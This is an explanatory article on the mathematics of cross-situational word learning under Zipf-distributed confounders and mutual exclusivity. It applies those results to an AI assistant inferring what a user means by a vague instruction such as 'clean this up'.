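# Inferring what a user means from many ambiguous instructions when some meanings are more common than others

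## The problem: one instruction, several plausible meanings, many occasions

Cross-situational learning means working out what a word or instruction means by combining evidence from the different occasions when it is used. Psychologists study it as one way children learn vocabulary, and since the mid-2000s a few physicists and linguists have built mathematical models of how long it should take. An AI assistant faces a similar task when a user keeps giving it the same vague instruction. In the models, learning can become extremely slow if one wrong meaning turns up almost every time the word does. The same may be true for assistants, but that depends on what is "more common" than what, which is easy to get wrong.

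Suppose a user repeatedly gives an assistant drafts with the instruction "clean this up", and always means "correct the grammar". Most of the drafts are also a bit long, so "shorten it" is a sensible reading nearly every time. How many drafts does the assistant need to see before it can tell which meaning the user intends?

The example is not far-fetched. Kikuta (2026), in *Edit Recommendation*, collected real requests in which people asked a chatbot to revise something it had just written. In the test set of 1,136 requests the median length was 41 characters, which leaves little room for explanation. Kikuta also searched for stock requests that would match as many of the real ones as possible, and the first pick was "Make it shorter and more concise." Offered blindly in every conversation, that one sentence matched about 6% of the real requests, against about 1% for a suggestion borrowed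 from some other conversation at random. So shortening is a common wish. (These figures count what users actually asked for, though, and not how often shortening would have been a plausible reading of something vaguer.)

### Quine's rabbit and the method of elimination

The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine gave the problem its standard form in 1960. In his example, a rabbit runs past, a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai", and a visiting scholar writes down "rabbit". In *Cross-situational learning*, Smith, Smith and colleagues list some other possible meanings: undetached rabbit parts, dinner, or "it will rain".

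Some rival meanings are harder to rule out than others. The learner can eventually rule out dinner and rain, because someone will say "gavagai" when it can't mean either. But undetached rabbit parts are present whenever a rabbit is. Blythe, Smith and Smith (2014), in *Word learning under infinite uncertainty*, think this was Quine's real worry, and they accept that no number of occasions removes such a rival. The learner has to find it less plausible from the start. "Shorten it" is a milder case, because the user's drafts will eventually include a two-line message that nobody could want shorter. The learner can use that message to tell the two readings apart, but it may take a long time to arrive.

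*Exploring the Robustness of Cross-Situational Learning Under Zipfian Distributions* (Vogt, 2012) illustrates the basic method with an invented word, "wakabu", which the learner knows is the name of a shape. On the first occasion, the learner sees a square, a circle, a triangle, a star and a diamond, so any of the five could be the meaning. On the second, the square and triangle are missing, which leaves circle, star and diamond. On the third, the circle and diamond are missing too, so "wakabu" must mean star.

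The assistant can treat "clean this up" the same way. Suppose the first draft is a rambling email, and the instruction could mean correcting the grammar, shortening the text, making it more polite or fixing the layout. The next draft is a set of private notes, which rules out politeness. The one after that is a single plain paragraph, which rules out layout. Grammar and length both remain possible as long as every draft has grammatical errors and is too long.

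The intended meaning, which the papers call the "target", is what the speaker means by the word. A confounder is a wrong meaning that is also plausible when the word is used. Smith and colleagues use the term only for a wrong meaning that has been present on every occasion so far, but the wider sense is now usual. The context size, C, is the number of confounders that accompany the intended meaning on one occasion. In Vogt's first scene C is 4, but Vogt also counts the star, which is the intended meaning, and gives the uncertainty as five. The top confounder frequency, a\*, is the share of a word's uses in which its most common confounder is also plausible. If the most common confounder for "clean this up" is shortening, and shortening makes sense for 95 drafts in 100, then a\* is 0.95. Learning time, t\*, is the number of utterances after which the probability that the learner has learned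 every word reaches a stated high level, often 99%.

Even without a dominant confounder, context size affects how quickly a learner can rule out wrong meanings. Smith and colleagues consider a case with five possible wrong meanings, three of which accompany the intended one on each occasion, with all combinations equally likely. No learner can rule out every wrong meaning in two occasions, because two sets of three drawn from five must overlap. After the second occasion, there is a 3 in 10 chance that one wrong meaning remains, a 6 in 10 chance that two do, and a 1 in 10 chance that all three from the first occasion do.

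Independent elimination takes each word separately and discards every meaning that was implausible on any occasion when the word was used. Blythe and colleagues state that this requires two assumptions: the intended meaning must be among the candidates on every occasion, and every wrong meaning must have some chance of being absent. Undetached rabbit parts violate the second assumption, because they are present whenever a rabbit is. An assistant violates the first if the user means grammar and the assistant doesn't think of grammar when reading one draft. Strict elimination would then discard the right answer permanently. Counting is a more forgiving method, which picks the meaning that has been plausible most often when the word was used.

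In a Zipf distribution, the kth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/k, so the most common item is ten times as frequent as the tenth. Words in a language roughly follow this pattern. Vogt criticized earlier models for applying it to words but making all the confounders (the other meanings a learner might infer) equally likely, as if a child hearing "papa" were as likely to have a male lion in view as another man. Vogt thinks meanings probably follow Zipf's law too, but concedes that this is hard to check as long as nobody can say exactly what counts as one meaning.

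Mutual exclusivity is the assumption that no two words have the same meaning. *Using Speakers' Referential Intentions to Model Early Cross-Situational Word Learning* (Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes the classic demonstration, in which an experimenter shows a child one familiar object and one new one and asks for the object with an unfamiliar name. The child hands over the new object. An assistant that already knew "trim this" to mean "shorten it" could reason likewise that "clean this up" must mean something else. *Stochastic dynamics of lexicon learning in an uncertain and nonuniform world* (Reisenauer, Smith and Blythe, 2013) found that the assumption removes most of the delay in word learning, up to a sharp threshold. But it can mislead an assistant, because many people use "trim", "tighten" and "cut" to mean the same thing.

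### Inferring goals from behaviour and from choices

AI researchers usually model what a person wants using rewards instead of word meanings. In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a number to each situation or action, and a system learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the reverse problem, which *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its observed behaviour. In the running example, the assistant might watch the user revise a few drafts by hand. If the user fixes every misplaced comma but leaves the long sentences alone, that is evidence that the user wants the grammar corrected. An early paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, identifies the central difficulty: a large set of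 reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal. When several reward functions fit equally well however much data there is, researchers call the problem partial identifiability. It closely resembles Quine's example of undetached rabbit parts.

Preference learning infers the reward function from a person's choices between options. For example, the assistant shows the user two versions of a draft, one corrected and one shortened, and the user picks the corrected one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, relies on such comparisons. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as two ways to solve the same problem. When a language model writes,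 the current state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the effect of the action is known exactly, because the token is added to the end of the text. Only the reward is missing. IRL reconstructs it from human behaviour and preference learning from human preferences, a contrast that also appears in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025). A single choice between the corrected and the shortened draft can separate two meanings that remain equally plausible after a dozen requests to "clean this up", provided the assistant offers both drafts. However, Sun and van der Schaar describe the reward signal in RLHF as both noisy and sparse, so one choice may not be enough.

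### How the two problems line up

| Word learning | Inferring a user's intent | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Instruction | "Clean this up" |
| Referent | Intent | Correct the grammar |
| Scene in view when the speaker talks | Interpretations open at that moment | Grammar, length, tone or layout, given this draft |
| Lexicon | The user's stable habits of phrasing | "Clean this up" always means grammar |

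The distinction between momentary intent and lasting habit comes from Frank and colleagues. A child who hears a sentence has to guess what the speaker means now, and also has to learn a lexicon that stays the same across situations. Knowing either would make the other easy to work out. Their model infers both together by searching for the lexicon that makes the recorded situations most probable, with a preference for small lexicons. In each situation, it allows the speaker to be talking about any subset of the objects present, or none of them. They tested it on two ten-minute videos of mothers playing with infants. In its best lexicon, 67% of the word–object pairs were correct, compared with at most 15% for models that only tracked which words and objects occurred together. In their view, purely cross-situational models treat a speaker's changing intentions as noise to average out. That does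 little harm if a user always means grammar by "clean this up", but more if the meaning varies between occasions.

*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) used inverse reinforcement learning to turn language commands into reward functions for an agent in a simulated visual environment. The learned rewards transferred to new tasks and environments, but a policy learned directly from the commands did not.

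The two columns differ in two ways. The word learner in the models only listens, whereas an assistant is likely to get a complaint from a user who wanted grammar fixes and got a summary. Also, the word learner chooses from a short list of discrete candidates, such as "star" and "diamond", but a reward function can mix grammar and brevity in any proportion, so there may be no single occasion on which the wrong answer is clearly absent.

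### Four things that can be unequal

"Some meanings are more common than others" could describe any of these:

1. How often the user gives each instruction. "Clean this up" may come every day and "make it sing" twice a year.
2. How often each intent arises, whatever words express it. The user may want shorter text five times as often as better grammar.
3. How often each wrong meaning accompanies a given instruction. "Shorten it" may be plausible in 95 of 100 uses of "clean this up", and "make it more formal" in 20.
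4. How often one instruction carries each of several meanings. "Clean this up" may mean grammar seven times in ten and shortening the other three.

The failure in the word-learning papers concerns how often wrong meanings, or confounders, accompany a given word. In Reisenauer and colleagues' model, each word has one fixed meaning. They write that basic cross-situational learning can perform badly when "meanings are drawn from a nonuniform distribution", but the meanings drawn are the confounders, not different things that speakers mean by the word at different times. When learners treat each word separately, the slow-down depends only on how often the most common confounder appears.

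*Cross-situational learning of large lexicons with finite memory* (Holehouse and Blythe, 2018) separates word frequency from inference more clearly. It uses φ for the rate at which each word comes up, and a for the probability that the learner infers a particular meaning when a particular word comes up. For the intended meaning, a is always 1. Each word has only one intended meaning, so how often each intent arises follows from φ and has no separate symbol. The notation cannot represent a word whose meaning changes.

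Vogt's simulations don't fully separate how often speakers intend a meaning from how often it appears as a confounder, because a single Zipf ranking determines both. A meaning that people often want to express is therefore also a frequent rival to all the others. That may be realistic, but the two frequencies can differ. Suppose the user wants shorter text five times as often as better grammar, but only says "clean this up" about two-line messages. Shortening is then hardly ever a plausible reading, despite being the more common intent, so the assistant learns quickly. If the user instead wants both equally often but says "clean this up" only about long reports, where both readings are plausible, the assistant may be stuck for months.

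Unequal use of the instructions also slows learning, because evidence about a rare phrase arrives slowly. This slowdown is bounded, unlike the trouble with confounders. Vogt cites an earlier calculation for a lexicon of 60,000 words, in which giving the words Zipf frequencies while keeping the confounders equally likely multiplied the learning time by about 11.6, whatever the context size.

People who ask whether an assistant will struggle because "some meanings are more common" generally mean either that some intents arise more often or that the same phrase means different things on different days. Independent elimination fails in the second case. Suppose "clean this up" sometimes means fixing the grammar and sometimes means shortening. When the user says it about a flawless but wordy draft, the assistant rules out grammar, and when the user says it about a two-line message, the assistant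 rules out shortening, so no candidates remain. The assistant is missing hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's feedback but is not in the data. Here, it is which of the two meanings the user had in mind each time. More feedback is not guaranteed to favour the more common meaning, because preference learning can end up combining conflicting answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores an option by how often people prefer it to the other options.

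## Learning each instruction separately: why one frequent rival meaning causes the delay

If "clean this up" always means "correct the grammar", independent elimination eventually finds that meaning, and it's easy to calculate how long this takes. The assistant permanently removes a reading from its list as soon as one draft rules it out.

"Shorten it" makes sense for 95 drafts in 100, so the chance that it is still on the list is 0.95 after one draft, about 0.90 after two, and 0.95ⁿ after n. That chance falls below one half at the 14th draft, but the assistant needs about 90 drafts to be 99% sure of having seen one that nobody could want shorter. It would need only seven if shortening made sense for half the drafts, and 459 if it made sense for 99 in 100.

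These numbers are optimistic because they assume that each draft is independent. A user who sends twenty versions of the same long report in a row provides evidence closer to that of one occasion than of twenty. Blythe and colleagues, in their work on infinite uncertainty, expect such repetition to multiply learning times by roughly the number of occasions it lasts, which slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

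### Equally common confounders, and then Zipf's law

A child has to learn thousands of words. In *Learning times for large lexicons through cross-situational learning*, Blythe, Smith and Smith (2010) calculated how long it takes to learn a whole vocabulary when all the confounders are equally common. They found that even if each word has 100 possible confounders (the papers call this number M) and 90 of them accompany the intended meaning each time the word is used, a learner could acquire 60,000 words from the speech a person hears in 18 years.

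If 90 of 100 equally common confounders are present each time a word is used, each confounder is absent from one use in ten. After about 88 uses, there is a 99% chance that all hundred have been absent at least once. The learner also works on every word at the same time. Blythe and colleagues wrote in 2010 that there is "no necessary link" between learning individual words rapidly and acquiring a large vocabulary.

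Vogt kept almost everything in this model but changed how often each confounder appears. In each episode, the computer picked a word with its intended meaning and then drew C different confounders according to Zipf's law. Vogt ran most of the 100-word simulations 2,000 times and recorded how many episodes it took for 99% of the runs to learn every word.

With 100 words and no confounders, this took 3,903 episodes, which is how long it takes for all the words to come up. With 50 possible confounders, 30 of them present each time (C/M = 0.6), it took about 4.2 billion episodes, roughly a million times as long.

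With 60,000 words and 100 possible confounders, learning stopped being feasible somewhere between C/M = 0.1 and 0.2, whereas with equally common confounders it had still been feasible at 0.9. With 10 confounders present (C/M = 0.1), learning took about 100 million episodes. Spread over 18 years, that is about 15,000 words a day, which a child could hear in a little over seven hours from a parent who talks a lot. With 20 present (C/M = 0.2), it took 2.9 billion episodes, and the child would have to listen for 210 hours a day. Vogt concluded that children must have fairly strong ways of narrowing down the candidates before they compare occasions, such as attending to whatever the speaker is attending to.

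Vogt attributes the size of this effect to the most common meaning almost always being present in a large context. If a single draw picks that meaning with probability p, its chance of being in a context of C meanings is at least 1 − (1 − p)^C. With 50 Zipf-distributed confounders, p for the most common is about 0.22, so with 30 draws the chance is above 99.9%. The real figure is higher still because the 30 confounders must all be different. The computer therefore has to keep drawing until it reaches some quite rare meanings, and by then the most common one has nearly always turned up.

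### A formula for the learning time

Vogt had to rely on simulation for the vocabulary as a whole. Reisenauer and colleagues found a formula, and its derivation shows where the delay comes from. It needs a few symbols:

- W is the number of words in the vocabulary.
- φᵢ is the rate at which the ith most common word comes up. Under Zipf's law φᵢ = 1/(μi), where μ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/W. Dividing by μ makes the rates add up to one word per unit of time, so time is just a count of utterances. For 100 words μ is about 5.19. The most common word then makes up 19% of utterances, and the rarest comes up about once in 519.
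- a\* is the top confounder frequency, here the same for every word.
- ε is the chance, at the learning time t\*, that the learner still hasn't learned some word. The calculations below use 0.01.
- W₀ is the Lambert function, which has nothing to do with the W above. For a positive number x, W₀(x) is the number w for which w × eʷ = x. For large x it grows about as slowly as a logarithm.

If a confounder is plausible in a fraction a of a word's uses, the probability that it remains plausible after every one of n uses is aⁿ. The number of uses by time t is random. Uses that eliminate the confounder arrive at rate φᵢ(1 − a), so the probability that none has arrived by time t is e^(−φᵢ(1−a)t).

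Each word has many confounders, and each has its own rate of decay. By the time the learner is nearly sure of having learned everything, only the slowest one matters. Take a word with two confounders, at 0.95 and 0.8. After 90 uses the first has a 1% chance of surviving, and the second has a chance of about two in a billion. The learner will have eliminated the second long before the first, so the calculation can leave it out. The chance that the learner knows the whole vocabulary at time t is then approximately the product, over all the words, of

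1 − e^(−φᵢ(1−a\*)t).

It remains to find the time at which this product reaches 1 − ε. Reisenauer and colleagues take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and approximate the sum by an integral. Writing z for (1 − a\*)t/(μW), the condition comes out as z × eᶻ = W/(−ln(1 − ε)). That is exactly the kind of equation that the Lambert function solves, so

t\* ≈ [μW/(1 − a\*)] × W₀(W/(−ln(1 − ε))).

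For W = 100 and ε = 0.01, the argument of W₀ is about 9,950, which gives W₀ ≈ 7.23. Multiplying by μW ≈ 519 gives t\* ≈ 3,750/(1 − a\*).

| Top confounder frequency, a\* | Uses of one word to be 99% sure its top confounder is gone | Utterances to learn all 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,750 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7,500 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 75,000 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 375,000 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 | 3,750,000 |

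The top row is within 4% of the 3,903 episodes that Vogt's simulation needed with no confounders. Reisenauer and colleagues also ran their own simulations and found very good agreement, even for small contexts. In those contexts, several confounders are about equally frequent, and ignoring all but one looks hard to justify.

The formula gives 4.2 billion episodes for 100 words only if 1 − a\*, the share of uses in which Vogt's most common confounder is absent, is a bit less than one in a million. A delay that extreme needs a rival about that persistent. A rival that is plausible 95% of the time multiplies the learning time by only 20. Raising that to 99% cuts the occasions without the rival from five in a hundred to one, so learning takes five times as long.

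### Unequal confounders can be better or worse

Making some wrong meanings more common than others slows learning in Vogt's simulations, but only because of what Vogt held fixed.

Vogt fixed the context size. If each use comes with C of the M confounders, the confounders' frequencies add up to C and average C/M. The highest frequency, a\*, equals this average when all confounders are equally common, and any inequality raises it. With C = 30 and M = 50, a\* is 0.6 if the confounders are equally common and about 0.999999 if they follow Zipf's law.

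When Holehouse and Blythe held a\* fixed instead, the effect reversed. They compared two vocabularies of 100 words. In the first, the confounders all had the same frequency. In the second, the most common confounder had that frequency, and the mth most common had that frequency divided by the square root of m. The second vocabulary was slightly easier to learn, because the learner quickly eliminated the less common confounders.

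If a word has 50 confounders, each plausible in 90% of uses, the learner needs about 81 uses to be 99% sure that it has ruled out all of them, since any one of them might remain. If only the most common confounder is plausible in 90% of uses, and the rest become less common in the way Holehouse and Blythe describe, 44 uses are enough.

In the second comparison, making the other confounders rarer also makes the contexts smaller (about 11 or 12 confounders per use on average, instead of 45), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of inequality. No comparison could, because the frequencies can't be made unequal while keeping both the context size and the top frequency the same as in the equal case. Learning is slower when the top frequency goes up and slightly faster when it doesn't, so inequality is only a rough proxy for a change in the top frequency.

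The assistant is slow to learn what "clean this up" means mainly when one wrong reading is nearly always plausible. A long list of unlikely readings doesn't delay it much.

### Even infinitely many confounders

Blythe and colleagues asked whether a learner could manage with infinitely many possible meanings. Many psychologists had assumed that a learner could not, usually citing Quine.

In their main example, the most common confounder is plausible in 99% of uses, and the mth most common in 0.99/m^0.01. The exponent is so small that the frequencies fall very slowly. The second confounder is plausible in 98.3% of uses and the thousandth in more than 92%. With infinitely many meanings, the average number of plausible ones per use is infinite, yet the learner finds the right meaning in a finite time. That time is close to ln ε/ln 0.99, or about 460 uses for 99% certainty (ε = 0.01), which is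 how long learning would take if the most common confounder were the only one. In simulations with from 2 to 16.8 million confounders, the learning times were the same for 99% certainty and above.

It works because small differences compound with each use. After 458 uses, the top confounder has a 1% chance of surviving and the second has only about a 0.04% chance. The chances for the rest shrink so fast that their sum is very small, even if there are infinitely many.

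The exception is when the frequencies fall off even more slowly, in proportion to one over a logarithm. The surviving chances then add up to infinity and the learner never finishes. This is unlikely to matter for an assistant, because with a top frequency of 0.9, the difference would only begin to show with more than 10¹⁸ confounders.

Blythe and colleagues also point out that some confounders don't slow learning. Suppose "cut the second paragraph" is a possible reading only when "shorten it" is one too. Then any draft that rules out shortening also rules out cutting the second paragraph, so the learner never has to rule out the narrower reading separately. A request can have any number of such narrower variants without taking longer to learn.

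### Slow, but not wrong

While the learner in these models waits, it keeps a list of possible meanings that includes the intended one, so it doesn't believe anything false. The list eventually shrinks to the intended meaning, as long as a\* is below 1 and that meaning is among the candidates every time.

An assistant has to send back a draft even while several meanings remain on its list. If grammar and length are both still possible, picking at random would be right half the time. Holehouse and Blythe estimate that a learner who adopts one of the surviving meanings as a working guess, and switches when the evidence rules it out, typically learns a vocabulary about 30% sooner than one who waits for certainty, because the guess is often already right. But if the assistant settles ties by choosing whatever users in general ask for most, it may wrongly shorten every draft until the two-line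 message arrives. So "slow but not wrong" guarantees only that the learner ends up with the right meaning, and the first ninety drafts may still be wrong.

### Waiting for the rarest phrase

The learning time t\* is a poor measure of how well an assistant serves its user for another reason. It is the time by which the learner knows *every* word, so it depends mostly on the rarest ones. Under Zipf's law, the ten most common of 100 words make up about 56% of all uses, while the rarest makes up about 0.2%, so the learner could go years without knowing that word and it would make little difference.

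With a\* = 0.95 again, t\* is 75,000 utterances. The learner is 99% sure of the most common word after about 480 utterances, of the tenth most common after about 4,800 and of the hundredth after about 48,000. Reaching t\* takes longer because the learner has to get all the rare words right together. After only 1,000 utterances, though, words the learner already knows account for an average of about 64% of what it hears. After 7,500, a tenth of the learning time, the share is about 93%.

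If a user has a few favourite instructions and many occasional ones, the assistant could be right nearly all the time long before it has learned what every instruction means. It learns a frequent instruction like "clean this up" within months, but may never learn a rare one like "make it sing".

This depends on a\* being the same for every phrase, which Reisenauer and colleagues assume for simplicity. Their more general formula lets it vary, and the slowest phrase to learn is then the one with the smallest value of φᵢ(1 − aᵢ\*), the rate at which telling occasions arrive. If the user gives an instruction every day but its rival is plausible 999 times in 1,000, a telling occasion arrives about once in 1,000 days. The rate is the same for an instruction that the user gives once in 500 days and whose rival is plausible half the time. The two instructions have the same effect on t\*, but the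 first causes the user much more trouble because it comes up every day.

Forgetting makes rare phrases even harder to learn. In Holehouse and Blythe's model, the learner's record of each word fades between uses, and the learner discards a confounder only when it has fallen far enough behind the intended meaning. If the time between uses is longer than the memory lasts, most of the evidence from one use is gone by the next. Assuming a child hears 1,800 words an hour for 12 hours a day, a model learner with perfect memory could acquire 60,000 words in 18 years with a\* up to about 0.9. A memory of about 100 days lowered that limit to about 0.8 at best.

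### The same quantity in machine learning

Machine learning researchers came across the same quantity while working on a different problem, partial-label learning (also called superset-label learning). In this problem, a program learns to classify things from examples that each have several labels, only one of which is right. Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, wanted to name the faces in the television series *Lost*. They knew from the screenplay which characters were in a scene but not which face was whose, so each face came with a list of possible names. If two characters always appeared together, the program could not learn which name belonged to which face.

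Cour and colleagues measure this difficulty by the "ambiguity degree", the highest probability, over all inputs and labels, that a particular wrong label accompanies the right one. Liu and Dietterich (2014) write it as γ in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*. Every example has only its correct label when γ is 0, but when γ is 1, some wrong label always accompanies the right one for some input, and the lists alone can't separate them. Cour and colleagues also note that when every list has the same number of extra labels, γ is lowest if all the wrong labels are equally common, which is the same point as the one about context size.

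The right labels never appear by themselves, so we can't measure the program's true error rate directly, only how often its answer isn't on the list. Cour and colleagues prove that the true error rate is at most this observed rate times 1/(1 − γ), the same factor as before. This is because a wrong answer is missing from the list with probability at least 1 − γ, so we observe at least that share of the program's mistakes.

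If an assistant always shortens the draft but the user always wants the grammar fixed, the true error rate is 100%. The observed error rate is only 5%, because shortening is implausible for just 5 drafts in 100. The true error rate then equals the upper bound for γ = 0.95.

Liu and Dietterich add a bound on how many examples are enough. It assumes that the right label is always on the list and that at least one of the classifiers the program can choose from makes no mistakes. Learning is then possible for any γ below 1, and for γ close to 1 the number of examples grows roughly as 1/(1 − γ), apart from a logarithmic factor. The word-learning formula grows in nearly the same way.

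Cour and colleagues show that their bound on the true error rises by no more than the share of cases with a very high ambiguity degree. A few rare phrases whose rival meanings are hard to rule out can delay t\* almost indefinitely, but they add little to the average error per use.

However, γ and a\* don't match exactly, and the difference matters for assistants. In the word-learning models, the input is just the word, and a\* is an average over all its uses, while γ, the ambiguity degree, is a maximum over inputs. If the assistant treats the draft as part of the input, then "shorten it" is certainly plausible for a given long draft, so γ is 1 even though a\* is only 0.95.

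The rule "when the user says 'clean this up', shorten long drafts and correct the grammar of short ones" is wrong for 95 drafts in 100, but it never gives an answer that the draft rules out. Liu and Dietterich prove that if such a rule is available, a learner that only minimises its observed errors can't be relied on to find the right one, however much data it has. They also show that γ = 1 is harmless if no available rule makes this confusion. An assistant that must give each phrase a single meaning is therefore safe, because the two-line message also settles what the phrase means for long drafts. A more flexible assistant would need another reason to prefer "always correct the grammar", such as that rule being simpler.

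## Assuming that no two instructions mean the same: the sharp threshold

An assistant that assumes mutual exclusivity can rule out "shorten it" as the meaning of "clean this up" as soon as it knows that "trim this" means shortening. It doesn't have to wait for a two-line message, and it may not need 90 drafts.

In the model that Reisenauer and colleagues studied, the learner does this the moment it learns any word. It excludes the meaning for words it has yet to hear, and also for words it has already heard but hasn't settled, so old evidence can become decisive later. Suppose an assistant has narrowed three phrases down this far:

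| Phrase | Readings still open |
|---|---|
| "Clean this up" | Grammar, length |
| "Trim this" | Length, layout |
| "Fix the page" | Layout, politeness |

The user now says "fix the page" about some private notes, where politeness doesn't matter, so the phrase must refer to layout. Since no two phrases mean the same, "trim this" can't also refer to layout and must refer to length, which means "clean this up" must refer to grammar. The assistant has learned three phrases from a single use of one of them. When it first meets a later phrase, all but one of the possible readings may already be ruled out, so it can learn the phrase from one use. Psychologists call this fast mapping. In *How to Learn a Language Quickly*, a Physics magazine article about the work, Blythe calls the method "a boot-strapping technique".

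### When the whole vocabulary is known

Chain reactions like this look hard to analyse, because what the learner gets out of one occasion depends on everything it has learned before. Reisenauer and colleagues got round the difficulty by asking what must be true once the learner knows every word. They found three conditions:

1. The learner has heard every word at least once.
2. For every word, each unnamed confounder (a wrong meaning that no word in the vocabulary expresses) has been implausible at least once.
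3. No candidate loop remains.

A candidate loop is a ring of words in which each word's meaning has so far always been plausible for another word in the ring. The smallest loop has two words. If every draft that came with "trim this" also had grammatical errors, and every draft that came with "clean this up" was also too long, then either phrase could mean "shorten this" or "fix the grammar". Assuming that the two phrases have different meanings doesn't settle which phrase has which meaning.

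Once the first two conditions hold, the learner knows the whole vocabulary exactly when there are no candidate loops. The proof is short.

Suppose some word is still unlearned. The learner has heard it, so at least one wrong meaning must have been plausible every time. That meaning must belong to another word, because the learner has already ruled out the unnamed ones. The other word must be unlearned too, or the learner would have excluded its meaning. So it also has a wrong meaning that has always been plausible, which belongs to another unlearned word, and so on. The vocabulary is finite, so this chain must eventually return to a word already in it, forming a loop.

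Now suppose there is a loop and the learner has learned every word in it. The learner must have learned one of those words first, even if the others followed in the same chain reaction. At that moment the next word in the loop was still unlearned, and its meaning had always been plausible for the first word, so nothing could have removed that meaning from the first word's list. The learner therefore couldn't have learned the first word, which is a contradiction.

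### Where the threshold comes from

To calculate a learning time from these conditions, Reisenauer and colleagues assumed that every meaning has a word, and that the meanings of common words are also the common confounders. In the running example, the user would often ask for shortening by name, and shortening would also be the most likely misreading of every other instruction. As before, there are W words with Zipf frequencies, and μ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W.

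Two things can then delay the learner. It has to hear the rarest word, which comes up at rate 1/(μW), and it has to break the loop between the two most common words. Other loops usually break sooner, because longer loops need more coincidences to survive and rarer meanings are absent more often.

The two commonest words come up at rates 1/μ and 1/(2μ). Each time, there is a probability 1 − a\* that the other word's meaning is implausible, and one such use of either word breaks the loop. So the loop breaks at rate

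(1/μ + 1/(2μ)) × (1 − a\*) = 3(1 − a\*)/(2μ).

The slower process governs the learning time. The two are equally slow when 3(1 − a\*)/(2μ) = 1/(μW). The μ cancels, which leaves

a\* = 1 − 2/(3W).

For 100 words, the threshold is 0.993. Below it, the learner knows the vocabulary about as soon as it has heard every word once, and no method could be faster. Above it, the learner must then wait for the loop to break, and the learning time is about −2μ ln ε/[3(1 − a\*)], where ε is the accepted chance that it hasn't finished by then.

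The value 0.993 applies when ε is very small, and at ε = 0.01 the switch happens at about 0.996. Many words are nearly as rare as the rarest one, and hearing all of them takes longer than hearing any particular one, so the loop has slightly more time to break before it becomes the bottleneck.

| Top confounder frequency, a\* | Utterances to learn 100 words separately | Utterances with mutual exclusivity |
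|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 75,000 | 3,750 |
| 0.99 | 375,000 | 3,750 |
| 0.999 | 3,750,000 | 16,000 |
| 0.9999 | 37,500,000 | 160,000 |

The same formula gives about 18 million episodes for a rival as persistent as the one in Vogt's slowest 100-word simulation, which took 4.2 billion.

Reisenauer and colleagues call the switch a dynamical phase transition. They mean that, in the limit as ε shrinks towards zero, the learning time divided by −ln ε stays at μW for every a\* up to the threshold and then starts to climb, with a sharp corner there. For any realistic ε, the corner is only a bend. The learner eventually learns every word on both sides of the threshold, and even on the slow side it finishes more than W times sooner than if it had learned each word separately.

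The threshold also depends on vocabulary size. It is about 0.99999 for 60,000 words but only 0.933 for ten, because hearing all ten words once takes so little time. If a user has ten stock phrases and a rival at 0.95, the rival is therefore above the threshold, where learning is slow. This hardly matters in practice, since the assistant would need fewer than 200 utterances, compared with about 3,100 if it learned the phrases separately.

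### The rival's own name has to be easy to learn

Most of this gain comes from the assumption that the common confounders are the meanings of common words. Holehouse and Blythe calculated that when words follow Zipf's law but every confounder is equally frequent, mutual exclusivity only roughly halves the learning time. The last loops to break are then between pairs of rare words. An informative use of either word settles both, which is why the time halves, but the learner seldom hears either.

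For 100 words and confounders that are each plausible 95% of the time, their formulas give about 51,000 utterances, which is fewer than 118,000 but far more than 3,750. There is still a threshold, but it comes when the confounders are plausible only about 30% of the time. So a confounder that is plausible 95% of the time can be on either side of the threshold, depending on whose meaning it is.

Hidaka, Torii and Kachergis (2017), in *Leveraging mutual exclusivity for faster cross-situational word learning*, came to a similar conclusion about a learner that counts instead of eliminating. In their model, a word with k troublesome confounders is slow to learn, but quick if the learner already knows the words for all k. When words are learned in random order, the chance that a given word comes after the words for all k of its confounders is 1/(k + 1), so only one in five words with four confounders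 is quick to learn. But if the troublesome confounders all belong to words that have none of their own, the learner acquires those words early and can soon learn almost any other word from a single use.

What the assistant can learn therefore depends on which drafts the user asks it to "trim". If some are long but free of errors, the assistant quickly learns that "trim this" means shortening, and it can then work out what "clean this up" means. If the user says "trim this" only about long drafts that are also full of mistakes, the assistant needs the meaning of each phrase to work out the other, and knowing that the meanings differ doesn't help.

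### A learner that forgets

So far the learner has remembered everything. In Holehouse and Blythe's model, its memory fades. The learner keeps a score for every pairing of a word with a meaning. When a word comes up, its score with each meaning that is plausible at that moment rises by one point. Between uses, all the scores shrink exponentially at a rate κ, so a memory lasts roughly 1/κ.

Fading would make no difference if the learner discarded any meaning that fell behind, because the intended meaning gains a point every time and a rival that misses one occasion never catches up. In the model, the learner therefore discards a rival only once it has fallen behind by a set margin, Γ. With Γ = 1.5, for example, missing one occasion isn't enough to rule out a rival, but missing two is, provided the second miss comes before half of the point lost on the first has faded.

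When forgetting is fast, halving a word's frequency multiplies its learning time by about 2^Γ, or about eight when Γ = 3. With perfect memory, the learning time would only double. The learning time depends much more on the margin than on the speed of forgetting.

A learner that uses mutual exclusivity does not need the margin, because once it knows a word, it removes that word's meaning from all the other lists at once. When memory fades, most of the evidence about rare words disappears between uses, so the last loops to break are between the rarest words instead of the two most common ones, as with perfect memory. Learning then always takes longer than hearing every word once, so the fastest regime no longer occurs.

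But the learning time now hardly depends on a\*, unless a\* is extremely close to 1. For a child with a 100-day memory, this removes the limit of about 0.8 on a\*. Almost any a\* works as long as Γ is below about 5, or about 2 if the child hears only 600 words an hour for eight hours a day.

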